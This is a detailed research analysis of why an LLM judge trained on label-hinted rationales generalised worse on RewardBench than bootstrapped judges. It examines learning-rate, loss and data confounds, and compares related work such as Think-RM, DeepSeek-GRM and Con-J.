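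The table uses figures from the paper's appendix, and some differ slightly from those in the main text. Mahan and colleagues' main text gives STaR-DPO's RewardBench score after training on UltraFeedback as 81.9%, which matches the second round (81.94%) rather than the third (82.60%). The abstract seems to use the third round, since its out-of-domain gains of 2% to 6% over the untrained judge fit 79.20% and 82.60%. These differences are too small to affect the comparison.

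### Safety and Reasoning

Most of RewardBench's Safety pairs set a refusal against an answer that complies with a dangerous or offensive request, and the refusal should win. In a smaller group, the request only sounds dangerous, as when someone asks how to kill a Python process, and the helpful answer should win. The Reasoning pairs set a correct maths solution against an incorrect one, or a correct short program against a version with a bug.

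Relying on surface qualities lowers a judge's accuracy in both categories. A refusal is often shorter and less detailed than the answer it should beat, and a buggy program can look almost identical to a working one. Habits that work well on everyday instructions, such as favouring detail, can therefore lead to wrong verdicts here.

After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO had its clearest advantage in Safety over models that write no rationale. It scored 91.0%, against 81.8% for the best PairRM-type model, which reads both answers together and returns a preference. In Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, a model that predicts the verdict token directly did about as well as STaR-DPO.

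Training on UltraInteract shifted the gains to Reasoning, where STaR-DPO reached 87.2%, up from 76.6% for the untrained judge. On the other categories combined, it fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The best verdict-only model scored 70.8% on Reasoning and the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance, although both had scored around 94% in-domain. STaR-DPO had thus learned something about checking solutions that carried over to new problems.

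Mahan and colleagues plot the rationalised judge's category scores without printing the numbers, but they report an overall score of 58.16%. If training on UltraInteract had hurt only Reasoning, the other categories would have stayed at about the untrained judge's 78.0%. With the four categories weighted equally, even a score of zero on Reasoning would then leave the judge's total at 58.5%, still above its actual score. With Reasoning as half of the total, the judge would need to score about 38% there, well below guessing. The loss therefore almost certainly extended beyond Reasoning, to tasks that have little in common with maths or code.

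### What the vote adds

Mahan and colleagues also report each judge's accuracy from a single sample. Subtracting this from the judge's accuracy with a 32-sample vote gives the gain from voting. These are the gains after the third round, in percentage points.

| | UltraFeedback: in-domain | UltraFeedback: RewardBench | UltraInteract: in-domain | UltraInteract: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-SFT | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
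| STaR-DPO | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| STaR-Rationalizer | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In the main text, Mahan and colleagues give slightly different gains for STaR-DPO: 1.6, 3.8, 4.6 and 4.9.

After training on UltraInteract, the rationalised judge did almost no better voting over 32 rationales per pair than writing one, much as a Bradley-Terry model would. STaR-DPO gained nearly five points from voting on both tests. After training on UltraFeedback, the contrast is weaker, and the rationalised judge gained slightly more than STaR-DPO in-domain.

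The rationalised judge's benefit on RewardBench also shrank with each round of training. After training on UltraFeedback, it fell from 4.1 points in the first round to 3.4 and then 1.9. After training on UltraInteract, it fell from 1.6 to 1.1 and then zero. STaR-DPO's benefit did not trend downward.

Taking a majority vote over a judge's samples helps on items where the samples disagree and most are right. Voting may therefore bring no overall gain either because the judge gives the same verdict every time, or because gains on items where most samples are right are cancelled by losses on items where most are wrong. For example, suppose a judge is right in 80% of its samples on each of 58 pairs out of 100, and in 28% on each of the other 42. A single sample is right about 58% of the time, and so is a vote over many samples, even though the samples often disagree.

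A little algebra narrows this down. Let $M$ be the accuracy of the vote and $S$ the accuracy of a single sample. Write $a$ for the average share of dissenting samples on pairs that the vote gets right, and $b$ for the average share of correct samples on pairs that it gets wrong. Then

$$S = M(1-a) + (1-M)\,b.$$

Since $b$ must lie between 0 and ½,

$$\frac{M-S}{M} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{M-S+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-M)}{M}.$$

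For the UltraInteract test pairs that the vote gets right, $a$ is between 0.4% and 5.5% for the rationalised judge and between 5.2% and 10.6% for STaR-DPO. The ranges barely overlap, so the rationalised judge's samples almost certainly agreed with each other more often on these pairs. On RewardBench, the same calculation gives a range from no dissent to about 36% for the rationalised judge, which is too wide to show whether its samples agreed more often than STaR-DPO's. Evidence is still missing on how often the 32 samples agreed on pairs that the judge got wrong.

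The UltraInteract figures fit early commitment, since a judge whose verdict is fixed before it begins to reason should show high agreement across attempts. They do not establish it, because a judge that reasons carefully and reliably would also show high agreement. And a judge that gives its verdict in the first sentence could still choose A on seven attempts out of ten and B on the other three, in which case voting would help. Voting shows how much the verdicts vary across attempts, not how early in the text each verdict is fixed.

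A more direct test is to change the order of the text. *JPO* (2026) does this on a different task, predicting the outcome of criminal cases. A teacher model saw each case together with the court's judgment and wrote a rationale for a student model to learn from. By default, the teacher put the outcome first and argued backwards. When the researchers told it to reason forwards from the facts and held everything else fixed, the student predicted the courts' sentences better.

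Training on forward rationales also made the student much more likely to change its prediction when a change in the facts should flip the outcome. To test this, legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The teacher saw the judgment in both versions, so the difference came from how it wrote the rationales, not from whether it knew the answer. This supports the idea that label-first text does particular harm, though the experiment used single cases rather than pairs of answers and did not compare either version with bootstrapped rationales.

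### Comparison with a judge that writes no reasoning

If the rationalised judge commits to a verdict early, it should also do about as well as a verdict-only model. Mahan and colleagues trained such a model on both datasets, from the same base model.

The prediction roughly holds after training on UltraInteract. The verdict-only model scored about 94% in-domain and the judge trained on label-conditioned rationales scored 91%, but both did badly on RewardBench.

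Early commitment seems a reasonable explanation of the UltraInteract result but an incomplete one of the UltraFeedback result. After training on UltraFeedback, the verdict-only model scored 78.9% on RewardBench, slightly above the untrained judge, while the rationalised judge scored only 69.5%. If early commitment had only removed the benefit of reasoning, the rationalised judge should have done no worse than the verdict-only model, so something else must have lowered its score. The voting figures also fit early commitment after UltraInteract but not after UltraFeedback, where the rationalised judge still gained about two points from the vote.

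The rationalised judge was also trained at a much higher learning rate than the verdict-only model, and this heavier training may explain part of the nine-point gap. The gap may equally come from the hinted text, because a judge that imitates poor arguments could learn worse criteria than one that learns only which answer won.

### The off-policy hypothesis

Mahan and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is off-policy mismatch, in which the judge "generates rationales different from those seen during training" on unfamiliar tasks. They say that the result needs further study. Their suggestions for future work include better ways of producing rationales from a known label, for instance by using stronger models or correcting bad rationales.

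The hypothesis has two parts. The accuracy scores cannot confirm either, but researchers could check each separately. The first is that the base model assigns low probability to hinted rationales when the label is absent from the prompt, which researchers could check by computing those probabilities. The second is that the judge's rationales on RewardBench differ from those it trained on, and differ most where its verdicts are wrong.

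The scores allow a rough check. Training on hinted text makes that text more probable under the judge, so the mismatch should shrink and each further round should do less harm. After training on UltraInteract, the successive losses on RewardBench were 9.2, 7.2 and 3.2 points, which fits this prediction. But the losses would probably have shrunk anyway as the judge's accuracy approached the level of guessing. After training on UltraFeedback, the losses were 2.0, 3.9 and 2.4 points, with no clear trend.

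A later experiment on the same base model counts against the broad version of the hypothesis, that any off-policy text does this kind of damage. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset in which people justify their preferences in writing. One judge learned from these justifications, and another from short explanations by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. A third learned from the long reasoning that QwQ produces before it answers, and *Think-RM* then trained this judge further with reinforcement learning. QwQ judged each pair ten times without seeing the label, and *Think-RM* dropped any pair that QwQ never got right.

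The base model wrote none of this text, so all of it was off-policy at the start. The justifications also resemble rationalised text in that people wrote them to defend a stated preference. The scores are percentages from a single sample.

| Source of training text | In-domain | RewardBench overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 67.5 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
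| Human justifications | 81.0 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 76.3 |
| QwQ's short explanations | 76.1 | 78.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 |
| QwQ's long reasoning | 74.9 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| QwQ's long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 85.2 |

Every judge improved on RewardBench by at least seven points. Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge, trained from the same base model, fell below its starting score on the same benchmark. Off-policy text can therefore improve out-of-domain judging. If it caused the earlier decline, it must have been a particular kind of off-policy text or a much larger amount of it.

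The comparison has limits. The training set was about a tenth the size of UltraFeedback, so these judges had less opportunity to drift from the base model. The untrained judge scored 71.0% here, which left more room to improve than in Mahan and colleagues' tests, where it scored 77.8% with a different prompt and voting. Dropping the pairs that QwQ never got right probably removed many mislabelled pairs as well as hard ones, whereas the rationalised judge trained on every pair.

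The category scores also repeat part of the earlier pattern. On Safety, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs scored 76.4%, below all four trained judges. The judge that learned from human justifications scored highest, though its rationales averaged only about 100 tokens. On Reasoning, the Bradley-Terry model beat both judges that wrote short explanations, and only the judges with long reasoning beat it. When Hong and colleagues trained on the shortest correct reasoning for each pair instead of the longest, accuracy fell on every benchmark. The longest versions contained more second thoughts, so this result also bears on whether hinted rationales do harm by leaving out doubts.

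Liu and colleagues found that their judges needed SFT on a stronger judge's reasoning to be effective, and they conclude that supervising the reasoning process may matter more than supervising the verdict alone. That reasoning was off-policy for the smaller judge, but the stronger judge wrote it while reaching its own verdicts, not to justify verdicts it had been given.

### Repeating the comparison on newer models

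No one appears to have published a repeat of Mahan and colleagues' comparison on a newer base model, with one judge trained on hinted rationales and another on its own unhinted ones. The 13-point and 21-point gaps therefore come from one paper and one small model, although they appeared with both training sets.

Changes in how developers train judges may explain why the comparison has not been repeated. Reinforcement learning lets them use information about good reasons without making the judge copy any text. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such method, in which the judge writes its own reasons for a verdict and the training procedure compares them with a list of reasons that people gave. Average precision measures the match, and it is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. The procedure multiplies this score by the reward for a correct verdict,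 so a judge that picks the right answer for reasons no person gave receives little or no reward. Like a rationaliser, this procedure uses information about why the preferred answer won, but the judge trains on text it wrote itself.

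## What the direct comparison cannot separate

The rationalised judge in Mahan and colleagues' experiment did worse on RewardBench than the bootstrapped judges, but the hint may not have been the cause. The rationalised judge was trained with a higher learning rate, probably on more items, and on text that no one seems to have filtered. The best bootstrapped judge was also trained with a different loss.

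### A learning rate twenty times higher

Mahan and colleagues trained the rationalised judge at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The other models they trained and report results for all used $10^{-6}$ or lower, and they don't explain the difference. A higher rate changes the model's weights more at each update, so it could cause general drift from the base model.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach measured this effect on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026). They fine-tuned it on one task at a time, then tested it on five others, including maths and refusing harmful requests. The training tasks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The changes below are in percentage points.

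| Training task | Learning rate | Batch size | Change on that task | Average change on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| MMLU | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| IFEval | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| IFEval | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |

Only the learning rate and batch size changed between the two runs on each task. The training text was off-policy in all four runs, yet the gentler settings did little or no damage.

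Joshi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B. At their highest learning rate, its scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required free-form writing, but only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. If judging follows the same pattern, a high learning rate would most harm judges that have to write a rationale before deciding.

It is less clear that a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ is high enough to cause this. At that rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost under three points on other tasks after being trained to use software tools. But that run made two passes over about 4,000 examples, and three rounds on UltraFeedback could involve more than twenty times as many training examples, counting repeats.

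A lower learning rate isn't always safer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning text for one pass at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 61.8% to 69.3%. One pass at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ lowered the score to 58.6%, but a second pass raised it to 69.4%, so the one-pass run had apparently stopped too early. On IFEval, though, the lower rate did more harm, and the second pass barely helped.

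Whether the model generates its own training text may matter even when researchers tune the learning rate. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning resists forgetting mainly because it uses on-policy data. Joshi and colleagues dispute this, but they did find an advantage for on-policy training on one of three tasks, bar-exam questions. They tuned each method for both learning and retention when training Qwen2.5-7B on this task. Ordinary SFT gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while an on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On the other two tasks, tuned SFT was competitive.

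To remove this confound, researchers would train both kinds of judge at several learning rates, including $10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and compare them on RewardBench at equal in-domain accuracy. Using one shared rate would be less fair, because a judge may need larger updates to learn text unlike its own. Measuring how far the weights moved would not be enough, because Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in that distance between runs that forgot badly and runs that did not.

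### A different loss for the best bootstrapped judge

The rationalised judge and STaR-DPO, which have gaps of 13 and 21 points between them on RewardBench, differ in their loss as well as their rationales.

STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO both use bootstrapped rationales and the same learning rate, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the loss matters. STaR-DPO scores 5.5 points higher on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and 7.2 points higher after training on UltraInteract, or about two-fifths and one-third of the respective gaps in the direct comparison. The hint, the learning rate and the choice of items could all contribute to the remaining 7.6 and 13.9 points, which are the differences between the two SFT judges.

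STaR-DPO also trains on a different selection of items. It needs a right and a wrong rationale for the same pair of answers, so it can't learn from an item that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong. Mahan and colleagues write that they sampled from each item only once per run, but a DPO pair needs two rationales. They may mean that they visited each item once and drew several rationales.

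If two samples were drawn per item, an item that the judge gets right with probability $p$ would yield a usable pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% when $p = 0.5$ but under 10% when $p = 0.95$. STaR-SFT favours easy items instead. Some of STaR-DPO's advantage may therefore come from training more on items that the judge gets right about half the time.

The control is a rationalised judge trained with DPO. For each item, a model would write one defence of the labelled answer and one of the other, and the judge would learn to prefer the first. The test would be imperfect because the two defences would probably name different winners in their opening words. DPO could then succeed by changing those words while leaving the reasoning mostly unchanged.

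Mahan and colleagues may have tried something similar. Their list of training settings includes a rationalised judge trained with IPO, a method closely related to DPO, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but they report no results for it. Those results would have shown how hinted rationales perform at the lower learning rate and with a loss that uses preference pairs.

### Which items got a hint, and who wrote the text

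The untrained judge was right on 67.75% of the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so the bootstrapping filter would have removed about a third of the training items in the first round. If the rationalised judge trained on all the items, it had about 50% more than the bootstrapped judge, and the extra items were the ones the untrained judge got wrong.

This could explain much of its in-domain lead over STaR-SFT. It might also explain some of the loss elsewhere, if many of the extra items have doubtful labels. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists UltraFeedback scores between 77% and 81% for recent judges such as Kimi-K3 and Qwen 3.6-27B, which score around 90% or more on some other benchmarks. Strong judges therefore disagree with about a fifth of the UltraFeedback labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, and others may be matters of taste.

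Wider coverage doesn't seem to be enough to cause the failure after training on UltraFeedback. The verdict-only model was trained on the unfiltered data, yet at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ it slightly outscored the untrained judge on RewardBench. This isn't conclusive, because a bad label may do more harm when it comes with a written argument. A better control would train the rationalised judge only on items that the bootstrapped judge got right, so that coverage couldn't explain any remaining gap.

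Every item probably got a hint, though the paper does not state this outright. The loss for the rationalised judge averages over the whole preference dataset, and the description of the experiment mentions no other source of rationales. However, the paper's summary of the original STaR method describes hints only for questions the model had failed. If only the failed items got hints in this experiment too, a much smaller amount of hinted text was enough to harm the judge's performance.

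Mahan and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the hinted rationales either. Their training schedule and their proposal to try stronger rationalisers in future suggest that the judge wrote them itself. But if another model wrote them, the comparison changed the model as well as the prompt. A repeat should have one model write both sets of rationales, one with the label and one without.

The researchers also seem not to have filtered the hinted rationales. The rationalisation prompt doesn't ask for a final verdict, so there was none to check against the label. The researchers presumably added the label to the end of each rationale. A rationale that made a better case for the losing answer would then have stayed in the training set, followed by a verdict it did not support. To test whether this matters, researchers could show each rationale to a model that hasn't seen the label, and keep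 only those that lead it to the labelled verdict.

### Comparing the two SFT judges

STaR-SFT and the rationalised judge are trained with the same loss, which makes them the closest match in the experiment. But STaR-SFT barely changed when it was trained on UltraFeedback, so comparing the two there can't show which kind of rationale does less harm for the same amount of learning.

The baseline on RewardBench is also slightly uncertain. Mahan and colleagues give 77.8% when they compare the untrained judge with STaR-DPO, but 75.18% elsewhere in the same passage. The rationalised judge scored 75.83% after its first round on UltraFeedback, which is a decline only from the higher baseline. After its second and third rounds, it scored well below both.

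UltraInteract is a better test, because STaR-SFT did learn from it. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each SFT judge and the untrained judge after each round.

| | In-domain gain | RewardBench loss | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-SFT, round 1 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 0.58 |
| STaR-SFT, round 2 | 10.4 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| STaR-SFT, round 3 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 0.51 |
| Rationalised, round 1 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 0.56 |
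| Rationalised, round 2 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 0.83 |
| Rationalised, round 3 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 0.89 |

After one round, the rationalised judge and STaR-SFT had lost about the same amount on RewardBench per point gained in-domain. On this measure, the rationalised judge's first round looks like more of the same training. The later rounds look worse for the rationalised judge, which gained under six points in-domain and lost more than ten on RewardBench between the first and third rounds. Over the same rounds, STaR-SFT gained about five points and lost about two.

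The ratios are only a rough guide, since a point is harder to gain at 90% than at 70%. The judges also can't be compared at the same in-domain score, because STaR-SFT finished at 80.10% and the rationalised judge had already reached 85.11% after its first round. Researchers could save copies of the rationalised judge during that round and test the first one to reach 80%. If it scored about 72% on RewardBench, the later collapse would look like the result of training too hard for too long. A much lower score would point to the rationales, or to the learning rate if that still differed.

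### Rationales from other models, without a hint

In another experiment on UltraFeedback, Mahan and colleagues varied which model wrote the rationales but did not show it the label. They filtered the rationales by verdict, as in bootstrapping. The judge was always Llama-3.1-8B. In most runs, another model wrote only the first round of rationales, and the judge wrote the rest. In one run, GPT-4 wrote all of them. The scores are percentages, by majority vote over 32 samples.

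| Writer of the first round | Round | In-domain | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 1 | 68.63 | 77.34 |
| | 2 | 67.68 | 77.61 |
| | 3 | 67.38 | 77.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 70.50 | 77.09 |
| | 2 | 70.13 | 68.78 |
| | 3 | 69.58 | 63.43 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 62.85 | 69.58 |
| | 2 | 68.55 | 75.63 |
| | 3 | 71.73 | 78.29 |
| GPT-4, for all the training | final | 62.60 | 70.52 |

The GPT-4 results support the off-policy hypothesis. Training on GPT-4's text lowered the judge's RewardBench score by seven or eight points, even though the label was not in the prompt. When the judge then trained on its own rationales, its score recovered from 69.58% to 78.29%, slightly above the untrained judge. Training on GPT-4's text throughout left the score at 70.52%. If that run was as long as the others, extra training alone doesn't explain the recovery, but the paper gives only one score for the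 run and doesn't state how many rounds it lasted.

Training on GPT-4's text also hurt the judge in-domain, where it scored about five points lower than before training. This differs from the failure of the rationalised judge, which occurred only out of domain. The judge trained on GPT-4's text may not have trained long enough to use GPT-4's way of arguing, much as Qwen3-14B-Base did worse on MMLU-Pro partway through training at a low learning rate.

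The run that began with Llama-3.1-70B is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. The first round, on the larger model's text, did almost no harm. The judge then trained on its own rationales for two rounds, and its RewardBench score fell by nearly 14 points to 63.43%. Under the hypothesis, this on-policy training should have protected the judge or repaired any damage. Mahan and colleagues describe the result as "somewhat worse generalization", which understates the drop.

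After one round, the judge trained on the larger model's text and the judge trained only on its own text were within half a point on RewardBench. Both then followed the same procedure, yet finished almost 14 points apart. The larger model's text may have taught the first judge a habit that did little harm initially but grew stronger as the judge trained on its own output. Filtering can strengthen a habit that leads to the right verdict in-domain, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

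The difference may also be partly chance, since Mahan and colleagues report only one run for each source. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning runs with three random seeds, average scores on other tasks usually varied by less than a point. But their main experiments trained in a single stage, and small differences could grow when each round learns from the output of the last.

Whatever the cause, this run ended with the same pattern as the rationalised judge, in which in-domain accuracy held up while RewardBench accuracy collapsed. Its final RewardBench score was six points below the 69.48% that the rationalised judge reached with the same training data. The pattern can therefore occur without the hint. It can also occur without a high learning rate, if these runs used the usual STaR-SFT settings. Either factor could still have caused it in the rationalised judge.

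Training a model on its own text does not always prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* reports severe forgetting in models trained only on text from their own starting version, and milder forgetting when the model wrote new text at the start of each pass. Mahan and colleagues' judges wrote new rationales for each round, but on UltraFeedback they trained on them for three passes, so even bootstrapped rationales became less on-policy as the round went on.

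The table can't show the effect of giving writers the label, because none of these writers was given it. Measuring that effect would require each writer to produce two sets of rationales for the same items, one with the label in the prompt and one without. If the label itself does harm, training on the rationales written with it should give worse results for every writer. If the harm comes only from training on text unlike the judge's own, GPT-4's rationales written without the label might do more harm than the judge's rationales written with it.

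### RewardBench and its successors

All these comparisons also depend on RewardBench, which has known flaws. *RewardBench* (2024) states that most of its pairs were built semi-automatically and then checked by hand, and that the format of the reasoning pairs may contain misleading cues.

Length is one such cue. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) reports that the longer answer wins 79.1% of the time in Chat, 29.6% in Chat Hard, 41.9% in Safety, 35.7% in coding and 6.5% in maths. A judge could therefore do well without reading the answers, by picking the longer one in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else. If no two answers are equally long and the four categories count equally, this rule would score about 72%, compared with 69.48% for the rationalised judge after training on UltraFeedback.

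A drop in RewardBench score may partly reflect a new bias toward longer answers, which would lower the score in every category except Chat. Researchers could check this by comparing the judges on pairs of answers that are similar in length.

A higher RewardBench score does not always mean a more useful judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' scores with the quality of the chatbots that developers trained using each model, and found a negative correlation among the top models. Differences of a few points between good judges may therefore mean little in practice, but a fall from 77.8% to 58.16% is harder to dismiss.

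The successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses new prompts from people, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Its scores correlate well with how useful the models are in later training. But it also has shortcuts, surface features that predict the label. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for such features, found that length and formatting were strong clues in one *RewardBench 2* category, and that apologetic refusals predicted the label without error in the safety category.

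*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) avoids disputes over taste by using difficult questions with objectively correct answers. In 2024, even GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on its response pairs, so an 8-billion-parameter judge from that year would probably start too close to chance for the test to show much of a decline. *JudgeProfile* lists scores of around 90% for several recent judges, which leaves more room for a decline, so JudgeBench would suit a repeat of the experiment on a newer and stronger base model.

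RM-Bench would reveal more about the cause of a decline. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles, from plain to long and heavily formatted, which gives nine pairings. In some pairings the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. *RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test, found that even the best reward models at the time struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

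If training on hinted rationales makes a judge rely on surface qualities, its accuracy should fall mainly on the hard pairings and change little where the styles match. If a high learning rate has damaged the judge's general ability to check answers, its accuracy should fall on both.

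## Other judges trained with the label or a reference solution in view

Mahan and colleagues changed several things at once, so their result alone can't show how much harm the hint does. Three other projects also showed the label to the model that wrote their training rationales, then tested the finished judges on outside benchmarks. None reports a collapse like the one on RewardBench, but none repeats the direct comparison either, because each also used unhinted rationales, hinted defences of the wrong answer, or a model trained to write rationales.

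### DeepSeek-GRM: a hint when sampling fails

DeepSeek-GRM is a family of judges from DeepSeek. For each item, the judge first writes principles, which are the criteria it will apply. It then critiques the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the main version from Google's Gemma-2-27B, first with SFT on filtered rationales and then with online reinforcement learning.

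A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the rationales for the SFT stage. It judged each item three times without seeing the label. The researchers discarded every rationale that scored the wrong answer highest, and every item the model got right all three times, which they considered too easy. Because the model rarely or never reached the right verdict on some items, they also added hinted samples. For these, they named the best answer in the prompt, drew one rationale, and kept it if its scores agreed with the label. For HelpSteer2 items, the hint also included how strongly the annotators preferred the winner.

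Liu and colleagues present hints as a remedy for hard items, but their description doesn't limit hints to those items. If they gave hints for every item, the easy ones that the first filter removed could have come back through the second.

They observed that hinted samples sometimes "shortcut the generated critique, especially for reasoning tasks", and took this as a reason to add reinforcement learning. They don't report how often it happened.

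Writing principles first may limit early commitment, because the rationale opens with criteria rather than a winner. But a writer who knows the winner can choose criteria that suit it. In the example about ocean animals, a writer given a hint for A would favour "gives the number of species requested", while one given a hint for B would favour "is informative". The judge has to choose its criteria without a hint, so training it on hinted principles could teach it to choose badly even when the critique that follows is sound.

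### Hinted and unhinted text from one writer

Liu and colleagues also ran ablations, retraining the judge with one ingredient removed. The table gives the scores after SFT, before any reinforcement learning. PPE has one part based on human preferences and another based on tasks with checkable answers. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Judging rationales in the SFT data | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
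|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Hinted only | 82.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Unhinted only | 83.0 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Both | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |

The paper prints an average of 68.0 for the unhinted-only judge, but its four scores average 67.7.

This is a cleaner test of the hint than the direct comparison. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote both kinds of rationale, and because it is not the judge, both were off-policy. The paper also lists one learning rate for the whole SFT stage. If the label in the prompt were enough to ruin a judge, the hinted-only judge should have done worse than the one with no judging rationales, but it did better on all four benchmarks.

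Liu and colleagues conclude that unhinted samples seem more important than hinted ones, possibly because of the shortcuts. Their evidence is weak. The difference in the averages is 0.3 points, or 0.6 with the printed figure, and they don't report how many rationales of each kind they used. The hinted-only judge scored slightly higher on PPE Correctness, which consists largely of maths, science and coding questions. If shortcuts were most harmful on reasoning tasks, it should have scored lower there.

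The judging rationales also made up only roughly 15% of the SFT set, which had about 186,000 of them and 1.07 million examples of general instructions. When the researchers removed the general instructions, the average fell from 68.8 to 63.3, which is lower than the score with no judging rationales. Part of that drop occurred because they started from the pretrained Gemma, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Still, the general data probably protected the judge against drift, and Mahan and colleagues mention no such data for their rationalised judge.

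Label quality differed too. UltraFeedback was one of several datasets in the mix, and Liu and colleagues relabelled part of it because of quality problems. Fewer of their hints may therefore have required a defence of the worse answer.

### Con-J: a hint for each side

Ye, Li and colleagues introduced the judge Con-J in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) and published a revised account as *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025). They trained Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on rationales that model wrote itself, using a DPO loss with a negligible amount of SFT added.

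Ye and colleagues sampled eight rationales per item, but sometimes all eight chose the same answer, which left no pair for DPO. If a model gets an item right 90% of the time, all eight samples agree about 43% of the time ($0.9^8 + 0.1^8$). The rate is the same for items it gets right only 10% of the time, where it has the most to learn.

For such cases, they prompted the model twice, telling it once that the answer labelled as better was better and once that the other answer was, and asked for a rationale each time. The two rationales formed a DPO pair, with the one defending the labelled answer preferred. The text describes this as a remedy for one-sided samples, but the printed algorithm adds such a pair for every item.

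Hinting both sides changes what the judge learns. Write $j^+$ for the preferred rationale with its verdict, $j^-$ for the rejected one, and $u$ for the prompt and both answers, as before. A DPO update moves the judge $\pi$ in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(j^+ \mid u) - \nabla \log \pi(j^- \mid u).$$

Suppose both texts begin with the same words, $h$. Each log-probability then splits into a part for $h$ and a part for the rest, $\log \pi(j \mid u) = \log \pi(h \mid u) + \log \pi(\text{rest} \mid u, h)$. The part for $h$ is the same for both texts and cancels, so the update doesn't directly make that opening more common, as SFT on $j^+$ alone would. Habits that hinted texts share in different words, such as arguing for only one side, cancel less exactly, but the judge still gets little reward for imitating them.

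The cancellation requires both texts to come from hinted prompts. If only the preferred text did, any trace of the hint would predict which text was preferred. The judge could then lower its loss by writing more like a hinted model, regardless of the answers' merits.

Early commitment doesn't cancel out between the two defences, because they can name different winners in their opening words. Con-J's output format puts the rationale before the verdict, but the rationale can still name the winner in its first sentence.

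### Con-J's results

The ablations cover three in-house datasets: creative writing, maths and code. All the tests are in-domain, and the scores are percentages.

| Judge | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct rationales | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO with hinted pairs (Con-J) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

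The hinted pairs added 11.1 points on creative writing and 7.6 on maths, but the 1.9-point gain on code is not statistically significant. These gains reflect two changes, because removing the hinted pairs also removed every item on which the eight samples agreed. A fairer test would drop those items from both judges' training data, or keep sampling them until a different verdict appeared.

SFT on correct rationales barely changed Con-J's scores, whereas the same kind of loss greatly improved Mahan and colleagues' rationalised judge in-domain. The learning rate may explain the difference. The 2025 version of Ye and colleagues' paper gives a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Con-J, one-fortieth of the rate for the rationalised judge, and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for a scalar model. The 2024 version gives $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for both Con-J and the scalar model. Both versions report the same scores, so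 the lower figure is probably a correction.

For the out-of-domain tests, Ye and colleagues trained another copy on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, after removing any prompt that also appeared in a test.

| Test | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Con-J |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | 59.0 | 81.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.5 | 73.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| RewardBench: Chat | 91.3 | 91.3 |
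| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 44.8 | 79.6 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 73.6 | 88.0 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 69.0 | 87.1 |

Con-J averages 86.5% over the four RewardBench categories, against 69.7% for the untrained model. Training that includes hinted rationales can therefore improve a small judge on the benchmark where Mahan and colleagues' judge got worse. Ye and colleagues didn't train a copy without hints on the public data, so the hints might have raised or lowered the out-of-domain score by a few points.

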